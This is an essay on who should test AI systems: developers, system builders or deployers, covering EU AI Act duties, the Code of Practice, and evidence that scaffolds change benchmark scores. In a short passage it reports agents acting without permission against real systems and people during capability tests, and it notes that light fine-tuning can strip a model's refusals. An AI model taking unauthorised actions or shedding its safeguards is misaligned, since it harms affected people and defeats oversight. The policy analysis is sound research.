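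Anyone who downloads a model's weights gains most of the access that makes the developer of a closed model a good tester. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers control of the weights as a possible reason to put duties on companies that modify models, since they may be more able to reduce the risk, but it notes that such a rule could seem to penalise open-source models unfairly.

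The developer is still responsible for testing a model before publishing it, and the AI Alliance accepts much of that duty. It says developers of open models can and should identify the most significant misuse risks, red-team the model before release, and supply user guides and safety tools.

Other critics of the NIST draft wanted more companies to share responsibility, rather than more freedom for developers. Writing for SIIA, a software trade association, Abbate and Lekas criticized the draft's "Insufficient Focus on the Full AI Value Chain" in *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit From Refinements*. They wanted the guidelines to cover deployers and the companies between developers and deployers. They also worried that lawmakers would make the voluntary recommendations binding before anyone knew how to follow them. A trade association can be expected to oppose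 costly rules, but moving work from developers to deployers would shift much of the cost from some software companies to others.

### Whether small builders can do the testing

The main reply is that many system builders cannot test their products properly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, uses this argument to justify a model bill on product liability. It says developers use contracts to push liability onto companies with "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" harms from the underlying model.

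There is good evidence that small companies test little. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products, all connected with one start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test sets with automated scoring. In 19, programmers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had little confidence that changing the model or the prompt had improved their product. The sample is small and comes from one network, but CDT had expected much the same of early-stage companies, which it thought would be eager to release products quickly and unlikely to have staff for managing risk.

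More established teams also do without formal tests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies used no benchmark sets and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. This may be reasonable, since the tasks were too specialised for one company's benchmark to serve another. People were also involved in the agents' work. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports from the same research that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Human checking can make up for some missing tests, provided the people doing it pay attention.

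System builders also publish little about their safety testing. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which develop their own models. Companies may run tests that they do not publish, but the public record gives little reason to leave all evaluation to system builders.

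Defenders of the position can answer that a company unable to find out whether its tool omits allergies should not be selling it to hospitals. A test by the model's developer would not help, since the developer has neither the company's prompts nor its patients. The company could hire an outside evaluator, or the hospital could insist on a supervised trial before paying. Money is an obstacle, but not always a decisive one. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, and that dozens of passes during development make frequent testing too expensive for many practitioners. The $55,000 for 30,000 trials would hurt a company of twelve people, but it is still a plausible cost of entering a medical market.

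That answer works for fitness for a use. It does nothing about severe misuse, which small companies cannot test for and criminals will not.

It also leaves the builder dependent on the developer for access. A builder that rents a closed model may see that the tool failed without being able to find out why. It may not even know which model it is testing. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies that serve models change the weights behind an address without notice. A builder could finish its 30,000 trials and find days later that the hospital is using a different model.

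## The case for dividing the work, and how European rules divide it

A third position is to divide the work so that each company tests what it controls and can foresee, because the developer is better placed to test for severe misuse and the system builder to test its own product. The European Union's rules are the fullest legal example of such a division, and they show how it can operate and which tests it assigns to no one.

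### Four grounds for giving someone a test

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties along the supply chain on four grounds: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

Control means whoever designs or runs a part of the system answers for that part. The developer controls the training data and the model's built-in safeguards, the system builder controls the prompt, and the hospital decides how much time doctors get to check a draft. Foreseeability means a duty falls on whoever can reasonably expect the harm. A developer can expect people to ask its model for malicious software, and a hospital can expect its doctors to trust a good tool too much. Benefit means those who profit from AI should bear some of the cost of its effects, as a polluter pays for a clean-up. Capability means having the skill, money and access to do the work.

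Benefit helps less than the other three. The developer, the builder and the hospital all gain from the tool, so this ground bears on who should pay for a test and hardly at all on who should run it. A regulator could apply the other three to one possible failure at a time:

| Possible failure | Who controls the cause | Who could foresee it | Who has the means to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps a gang to break into a network | Developer | Developer | Developer |
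| A 150-word limit in the prompt makes the tool drop allergies | System builder | System builder | System builder |
| Doctors sign drafts without reading them | Hospital | System builder and hospital | Hospital |
| The model confuses two drugs with similar names | Developer | Developer and system builder | Developer and system builder |

The confused drug names are the difficult case, because the developer could retrain the model and fix the problem for every customer, while the builder could catch it by checking each note against the hospital's drug list. Teichmann would divide responsibility for a high-risk system's accuracy among three parties. The developer trains a robust model and discloses the limits it knows of, the company that builds the system validates it for its particular use, and the deployer monitors it afterwards. Teichmann thinks this stops companies from blaming one another,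 but it could have the opposite effect if the builder assumes that the developer has tested for confused drug names and the developer assumes that any medical company would test for them.

The grounds can also point to different companies. The twelve people who make the note-taking tool control its prompt but may lack the skills to test it well. A developer that publishes its model's weights has the skills but almost no control after publication. Teichmann gives more weight to control in that case and accepts lighter duties for the developer. That makes sense for monitoring but less sense for tests before release, when the developer still has full control and knows it is about to lose it.

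The work of evaluating fairness is hard to divide because what counts as fair depends so much on the use. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide the work between "providers", who make models available, and "deployers", who put them into applications and include most system builders. They would not ask a provider to prove that its model is fair. They point out that a model that never produces racist language may be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

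They do ask the provider to study how its choices affect bias, including which biases survive fine-tuning, and to disclose which companies use the model and in what fields. A provider that cannot afford the research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. The deployer should disclose who its users are, how the system personalises its answers and what people use it for. The deployer should also test the system before and after release, on both real and invented data, with help from outside testers.

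The developer is therefore left with the tests that only it can run, such as training two versions of a model on different data and comparing them.

### Two tracks in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has one set of duties for models and another for systems.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model, which normally means the developer. The developer must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, give certain information to system builders, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 53 requires developers to record their tests, but the requirement to run demanding ones is in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm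 across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers, rejects the argument that good safeguards should take a model out of the class. The classification therefore depends on what the model can do.

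The second track covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web guide to the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit, and the AI parts of surgical robots. The provider of such a system, usually the system builder, must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and ensure it is suitably accurate. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets these requirements. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

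The hospital's tool might fall outside both tracks. A program that only writes up what people said in a consultation may not count as high-risk. One that recommended a dose would more likely count as a medical device, and it would be high-risk if the law on medical devices required an outside assessment. If the note-taking tool is not high-risk, the AI Act requires nobody to check how often it omits an allergy, although other laws may.

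The two tracks also have different timetables. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the new dates as late 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, the EU can punish a developer for poor testing of a very capable model, but it cannot yet use the high-risk rules against a company whose CV-sorting tool nobody has tested properly.

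### When a system builder takes on a provider's duties

When a developer supplies a model and another company builds a product on it, the developer ordinarily has the model duties and the builder has whatever duties apply to the product. A developer that puts its model into its own chatbot has both sets of duties.

The European Commission describes one case in which a system builder takes on the model provider's duties without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids anyone to use or distribute its model in the EU, but a builder sells a product that uses the model there anyway, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider. The builder would then have to document training it had no part in and, if the model carried systemic risk, evaluate that risk too. Without this rule, a model could enter the EU with nobody responsible for it. But the rule assigns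 duties to a company that probably cannot perform them, and its practical effect is presumably to make builders choose another model.

Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Schnurr's example is a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose a high-risk purpose, even if it changed no parameters. This fits the principle well, since the chat system's supplier did not choose that purpose and may not know about it.

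Other cases are less clear. A company might give all its staff a general assistant, which people in the personnel department then start using to compare candidates. The assistant is now doing part of a recruiting tool's job, though nobody built it as one. Schnurr worries that a low threshold for counting as a provider would include many ordinary users of AI, such as a university whose lecturers draft exam questions with a chatbot. His paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all prefer a high threshold, but the example is fair. He also doubts that the rule suits agents. An agent with access to a company's records might begin to do high-risk work on its own, and it is unclear how a rule based on who changed a system's purpose would apply when nobody changed it.

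Updates cause a related problem. A supplier may replace the model inside a high-risk system with a newer one that gives noticeably different results. Whether this counts as a substantial modification, and so requires a new conformity assessment, depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital has four AI systems from different suppliers, and the first produces a risk score that other systems use. The first supplier recalibrates its score, as its approved plan allows. The system that monitors patients after surgery now receives scores unlike the ones its maker tested it on, so it may miss a deteriorating patient even though nobody has altered it and each company has tested what it controls.

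According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with high-impact capabilities and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

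Almost no system builder will come near this. Suppose that the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. The maker of the hospital's tool fine-tunes a version with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of medical notes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 1/170,000 of the threshold. (The figures for the model and the notes are invented.) The Commission intends this result. A spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and should not carry all of a provider's obligations for a small change, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Those who cross the threshold mainly have to document their modification.

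The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A little fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that did this would stay far below the threshold, so the original developer would still be the only one with duties for the model. That is tolerable only if the original developer tested what the model could do without the refusals.

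### What the Code of Practice asks a developer to test

Article 55 is short, so developers can turn to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for what a good enough evaluation looks like. Evaluations are covered in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted under a group of independent experts who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the Article 55 duties. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. It must also look for other systemic risks.

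Under the chapter, a developer has to consider what a customer's product would enable the model to do, but does not have to certify the product. In recital (b), signatories recognise that the chapter concerns models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". According to the next sentence, their assessments should still include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture, the other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available when it runs.

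Appendix 3.2 turns this into a standard for testing. Signatories must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must also match the expected use context, for example by giving the model an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools. Two kinds of integration inform that context:

- integrations that are planned or considered for the model
- integrations that similar models already have, if the developer knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model

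A coding agent that the developer plans to sell is the easy case. If the agent will have a command line, access to files and several hours to work, the developer has to test the model with something equivalent. The duty to match attackers may require the developer to test more than its own product. If the product stops after 200 steps, attackers with their own scaffold would remove that limit, so the developer also needs to test longer runs.

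The second case is a medical tool. Suppose the developer has never sold anything to a hospital, but rival models already run in tools that read patient records, search the medical literature and look up drugs. The developer has read about these tools and has no good reason to think its own model won't be used in one, so it should test the model with similar databases and search tools. It would test for systemic risks, such as whether those tools make the model more useful to a novice who wants to produce a pathogen. It would not count how often the model leaves out a patient's allergies, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an older model would leave out allergies too, probably more often.

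The appendix does little for a use that nobody has heard of. A start-up might, for example, connect the model to the sluice gates of several thousand farms and let it bargain over irrigation water. If no one had planned or considered this use when the developer ran its tests, and no similar model was doing it, the developer has no duty to match a context it could not have known about. Other parts of the chapter provide some protection. Signatories must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, and they must leave a safety margin, as in the US draft guidelines. A margin may help if the start-up's scaffold makes the model somewhat better at planning, but it does not show what would happen to the farms.

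Two phrases in the appendix are ambiguous. "Planned or considered" does not specify by whom, so a customer who describes a new product to the developer's sales staff may have brought it within the duty. It is also unclear what a developer must do to "exclude" a use. Terms of service can forbid a use without preventing it, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can exclude very little. On a strict reading, the developer with the least control over its model must match the widest range of uses. That is hard to reconcile with basing duties on control, though it makes sense before a release that cannot be reversed.

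### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 covers what tests before release will miss. Signatories must keep gathering information about the model's capabilities and effects for as long as it is on the market. If a developer runs its own systems on the model, such as a chatbot or the coding agent, it must monitor the model as part of those systems. For systems run by others, the chapter lists possible methods, including user feedback, rewards for finding faults, searches of public forums and known malware, and analysis of logs in ways that protect privacy.

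This follows the principle closely, because a developer can see every step its own agent takes but may see only the requests that a customer's product sends, or nothing if the customer runs a downloaded copy. The chapter does not give developers a right to inspect customers' products, which spares system builders the intrusion they fear. As for them, it only requires the developer to tell them how to report serious incidents, either to the developer or to the authorities.

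Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. These evaluators might try scaffolds the developer did not think of.

A developer may have to test its model again because of what it learns. It has to update its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Commission's examples of such reasons include new tools, more computing power at run time and a material change in how other systems use the model. For a developer's most capable models, an update is normally due at least every six months. Such an update might bring the irrigation start-up into the assessment, perhaps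 half a year after the gates began to move.

### Objections from both sides

People who want developers to do more object that the demanding tests cover only systemic risks. Raman and colleagues argue that the Code concentrates on serious incidents and neglects the accumulated effects of biased outputs. The work is divided so that system builders, who can test properly for ordinary failures, are responsible for them. That is right in principle, but somebody has to hold builders to their share, and the high-risk rules are not yet in force and will not cover every product that matters.

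The same difficulty is greater for fundamental rights. They are on the chapter's general list of risks that developers must consider, along with privacy and non-discrimination, but they are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Much of the work of assessing them therefore shifts towards system builders and deployers. A good argument for this is that the maker of a hiring tool can check how it treats real applicants, while the model's developer cannot.

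The argument is incomplete because, as Raman and colleagues point out, the same people may lose out repeatedly if many employers use the same model. Suppose that 500 employers rank CVs with tools built on one model, and that it slightly undervalues people who took several years off work. Each employer's test might show a difference too small to worry about, but an applicant who took that time off would face it at every one of those employers they applied to. No single builder can see this pattern, but the developer might, as might a regulator who knew which products used which model. That is why Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose their customers.

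Another objection is that the Code may reward ignorance. A developer must match integrations of similar models only if it knows of them, so a company that avoids asking what others are building has less to test. The chapter limits this somewhat by requiring signatories to search for relevant information, with methods such as market analyses, incident databases and interviews, and to explain to the AI Office what they have assumed about how others will use the model. A developer could not credibly claim never to have heard of medical tools. But the methods are only examples, and the search need only be as deep as is "appropriate", so a company could search superficially and still defend its effort. A duty to match integrations that the developer knew of *or should have known of* would be harder to avoid.

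Critics on the other side complain that these requirements are too burdensome. The chapter considers at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations, and it also calls for outside evaluators, monitoring and repeated reports. Tests with powerful tools can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten runs.

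The usual answer is that these costs fall on a handful of very large companies. Signatories can also reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and they can skip some of the work for a model that is no more capable or risky than one they have already assessed. This answer is convincing if the group stays small, but the experts who led the drafting worried that it would not. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to models at the frontier. Otherwise, a company with the fiftieth-best model would have to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities that better models had already made available to everyone.

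### Enforcement, and what other countries do

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. A request for information is not a finding that a developer tested badly, but developers can no longer treat their evaluations as private.

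The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. This could matter a lot to the division of work, because a system builder that finds a fault in a model can now report it to the office and not only to the developer its product depends on.

The Code has limited legal force. Developers may use it to help show that they comply with Article 55, but only official European standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). No such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. Developers that have not signed must still satisfy Article 55 and explain to the AI Office how they do so, but they have not promised to match the expected use context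 under Appendix 3.2.

Few other places go this far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are influential in AI policy but have no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions on evaluation, 136 in all. Only six of these provisions were in binding law, and only four of the six required an evaluation. Self-assessment by organisations was by far the most common arrangement. Outside the EU and South Korea, the duties applied to systems based on the context in which they are used, not to models based on their capability. The study is inconsistent about South Korea. Its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on model developers to evaluate, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean AI law as one.

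Most of these twenty countries have little power over American and Chinese developers, so they regulate the banks, hospitals and public offices within their reach. Schwab and colleagues found that about four in five of the bodies involved existed before they were given AI to supervise, and a financial regulator naturally writes rules for banks. The rules therefore do not show that twenty governments weighed the options and chose testing by system builders. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have instead built up public bodies that can test models themselves, though developers take part voluntarily.

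### Four questions that separate the positions

The European rules contain something of all three positions, and whether they have the balance right depends on four questions.

1. Do tests of a model predict how systems built on it perform? If they do, one good test by the developer can serve thousands of builders. If they do not, every builder has to start again.

2. Can a developer foresee uses that it did not plan? The Code's duty to match the expected use context is worth little if the dangerous uses are the ones nobody expected.

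3. Who answers for harm when a system fails? Europe's revised Product Liability Directive is one attempt to settle this after the event, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to test beforehand, whatever the regulators ask of it.

4. Can developers and system builders share tests and results? Without the developer's findings the builder repeats work or misses things, and without the builder's data the developer tests a product that exists only in its own laboratory.

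## Whether tests of a model predict how systems built on it perform

If a developer's test results carried over to other companies' systems, one good test could replace thousands. The score itself might carry over, so that a model that answers 80% of drug questions correctly in the developer's laboratory does about as well inside the hospital's tool, but the evidence for this is weak. The ranking might carry over even when the scores do not, so that the better of two models also makes the better tool. The evidence for this is mixed. Or a result might at least set a limit on what systems built on the model can do, and the evidence for this depends on whether the model passed or failed the test.

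### One model in two scaffolds

The clearest comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs it, tests some models in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

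A fuller breakdown exists for GPT-6 Astra, the version that came out in September. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can go on using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

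| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The model did better in the adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with its reasoning at maximum. At maximum effort, the run in the adapter also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 in the standard harness, partly because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning does not have to repeat it. A tester therefore cannot assume that a large budget makes up for a poor scaffold.

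The improvement ranged from 36 points to 80, partly because every adapter score is close to 100%, so the lowest standard scores had the furthest to rise. But someone who saw only the standard scores could not have predicted the adapter scores. Low effort scored worse than no effort in the standard harness but better in the adapter.

These results show that the capability ceiling for these games is close to 100%, and that testing only in the standard harness would have greatly underestimated it. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because the harness cannot play the games without a model. The results provide almost no evidence about whether a system is fit for a particular use, and ARC Prize warns that games with fixed rules and goals do not represent the complexity of the real world. The eleven-point gap that Lu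 and colleagues found between two commercial products running the same model is smaller, but it is better evidence about fitness because their tasks came from companies' actual work.

### Gains after release

A model's measured ability can rise a long way without retraining, and the ranking of models can change from one kind of puzzle to another. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.4%.

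OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, through its own interface, retaining the model's reasoning between steps and condensing its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a higher score than Opus 5's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize answered that it leaves out each provider's special settings to keep comparisons fair. That policy is reasonable for ranking models but poor for finding the highest score a model can reach.

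Opus 5 also did better in a different scaffold. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model performed in Strands' own open-source kit for building agents. The kit turned each game board into text, logged every move, and let the model search the log and write small programs to work out its next moves. Over 25 games, the model wrote 734 of these programs and completed every level. The ranking of the two models therefore depended on whose software ran them.

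In the earlier example of a safety margin, the developer allowed 20 points for better prompts, tools and scaffolds invented after release. On these figures, Opus 5 would have needed a margin of about 70 points within five months.

That comparison probably overstates the problem. Strands Agents was advertising its own product and seems to have used the public games, while ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished ones. The standard harness is also deliberately bare. A developer that followed the European code's or the US draft guidelines' recommendations on testing for dangerous capabilities would have given the model a command line and files, much as Strands Agents did. Most of the 70-point difference therefore comes from leaving out ordinary tools. The gain still available after a thorough test should be smaller, but developers need an estimate of it to set their margins, and these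 results don't provide one.

### A scaffold that helps one model and not another

A developer might try to solve this by measuring how much a new scaffold adds to an older model's score, and then adding the same amount to the new model's. This works only if models and scaffolds contribute separately to the result:

φ(m, s) = a_m + b_s

Here φ(m, s) is the score of model m in scaffold s, a_m is the model's contribution, and b_s is the scaffold's. If the equation held, anyone could measure b_s once, with any model, and use it for every other model.

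Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They gave each of three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) four sets of standing instructions. The first made the model a plain chatbot. The second had it ask for missing information before it answered, and the third had it propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm it. The fourth, the verification scaffold, had it state its assumptions and how sure it was, and suggest ways for the user to check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under each set of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. In one prompt, a patient on blood pressure medicine asked whether a potassium supplement was safe.

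Two coders who did not know which instructions had produced each transcript rated from 0 to 2 how well the answers helped the user check them. The verification scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot with no instructions to help the user.

Measured on Claude, then, the verification scaffold is worth 1.58 points. Adding that to GPT-4o's score predicts 1.91, and the real figure was 0.33. Averaging the two models' gains does not help. The average is 0.79, which predicts 1.12 for GPT-4o and 1.21 for Claude, so it is badly wrong about both. The small room for improvement near the top of a scale cannot explain this result, because GPT-4o started lower than Claude and had more room to rise. The equation needs another term:

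φ(m, s) = a_m + b_s + c_ms

The new term, c_ms, is the effect specific to this combination of model and scaffold. Statisticians call it an interaction, and the only way to measure it is to test the two together.

A cautious developer could still add the largest gain seen with any model to the measured score. But if that gain is 70 points and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, every model would cross the threshold whatever its measured score. With a smaller allowance, the score would affect the decision, but some model's gain will eventually exceed the allowance.

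The study is small. GPT-4o is a much older model than Claude Opus 4.7, so the difference between them may mainly reflect their generations. The scaffolds were only prompts, with no tools or memory, and different wording might have changed GPT-4o's scores. The scores also measure what the models did when told to help, not the most that anyone could get them to do, so the experiment is evidence about fitness for a use and only indirectly about maximum capabilities. If the hospital's tool relies on an instruction to mark any dose the model is unsure of, that instruction may stop working when the builder switches to a model with better test scores.

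Vishwarupe and colleagues also had coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it. A developer could therefore report excellent results on all 16 without telling the hospital anything about how easily a tired doctor could spot an invented dose.

### Identical runs with different results

A system's test results may not predict even its own later performance, because agents often fail at tasks they have already solved. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the team that did the reliability study described earlier, raises this problem with NIST and draws on more than 500 benchmark runs.

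Two agents with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose each completes 70% of its tasks. If an agent fails on the same 30% every time, a builder can find out which tasks those are and give them to a person, but this doesn't work if the failures change from run to run. Evaluators can tell the two kinds of agent apart only by repeating the same tasks.

Some of OpenAI's figures for its own models allow a rough check of which pattern applies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on SRE-Bench, a test of whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the share solved within four attempts would have been

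1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

The model failed about 31% of the tasks four times in a row, far more than chance would predict, so its failures were mostly not bad luck. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with the 99.98% expected if each attempt were independent. It also failed a few tasks on all four attempts, but far fewer.

The four-attempt figure belongs with the evidence on ceilings, but the repeated failures are relevant to fitness. If a developer published which kinds of task its model keeps failing, builders would know what to check in their own systems. That may be more useful to them than the average score, although a builder's scaffold could remove some of those failures and add others.

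The Princeton researchers found other weaknesses that a single accuracy figure conceals, most of which concern fitness. Agents often coped well when a tool timed out or returned garbled data, but failed when someone phrased a request differently. Most could not tell which tasks they would get wrong, so a builder cannot rely on the agent to ask for help. Failures ranged in severity from an answer in the wrong format to a deleted database. In a simulated customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers discovered this by reading transcripts and would have missed it if they had looked only at the final scores.

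Errors in the test can distort such findings. Some of the customer-service tasks had wrong answer keys, so an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident. When the researchers removed those tasks, nearly every agent's ability to predict its own success appeared to improve.

The researchers suggest that anyone who reports a score should also specify whether the system is meant to assist a person or replace one. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement. The model's developer usually cannot know which use a customer intends.

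### Parts that pass their own tests

A system can also fail even when every part of it works as its maker intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how the parts of a system change what other parts receive, so that their effects build up along the supply chain. The paper's main example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff.

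1. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed".

2. A database adds the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and working late at night.

3. Another company's service reads all of this and classifies it as a mental-health crisis.

4. The classification triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the server that runs the chatbot.

5. A language model writes a caring reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report.

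The employee was only having a bad afternoon, but now has a workplace mental-health case. The database retrieved relevant messages, the classifier erred on the side of caution, and the model followed the plan it received. The model's developer could not have found the problem by testing the model, however thoroughly, because the model wrote a good reply to the situation the system described.

An invented example shows how this could happen with a classifier that passed its own test. Suppose its maker tested it on single messages and accurately measured a rate of 1 false crisis report per 100 ordinary messages. With several late-night messages attached, the rate rises to 1 in 10, because the classifier is now reading a kind of input its maker never tested. If 20,000 employees each write one such message a month, the company gets 2,000 false reports a month instead of the 200 it expected from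 the maker's figure.

Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often cascades happen or how much harm they do. They cite work in which chains of small AI models performed worse as errors accumulated, but those chains are quite different from a chatbot that files reports about employees. To measure the problem, researchers would need to compare a complete system's failures with those its makers would have predicted from tests of each part, and repeat this across many products. The chatbot example shows that good component tests can miss a serious fault, but without such a measurement we don't know whether this is common.

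The developer cannot test every combination of parts, just as it cannot test every deployment context. But the builder needs to test only the combination it will sell, and an ordinary trial with a few hundred staff might well have exposed the false reports. Neumann and Singh reply that the builder may learn from such a trial that something went wrong, but not which part caused it. That makes the fault harder to repair, particularly when different companies run the parts, but the builder would still know not to launch the product.

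This advantage shrinks with agents that pick their own tools while they work. An agent may search for a service that suits the task and connect to one its builder has never heard of, so the builder has not seen the combination either. The builder can restrict the agent to tools it has tested, but that gives up some of the usefulness for which people buy agents. The cascade argument concerns fitness for a use, and for that it favours testing by whoever assembles the parts.

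### What developers disclose about elicitation

How useful a score is to other companies depends on how the developer got it, and many developers publish little about their methods. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with the standard in Appendix 3.2 of the European code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described at least some of their methods. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done more than they published, but outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or little effort by the testers.

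The three developers that described their methods gave different amounts of detail. Anthropic reported that it had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools, tested variants that had not been trained to refuse, and improved its prompts after studying failures. OpenAI said it had used similar techniques for GPT-5 where relevant, but did not specify which evaluations used which techniques. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts and the length of some runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

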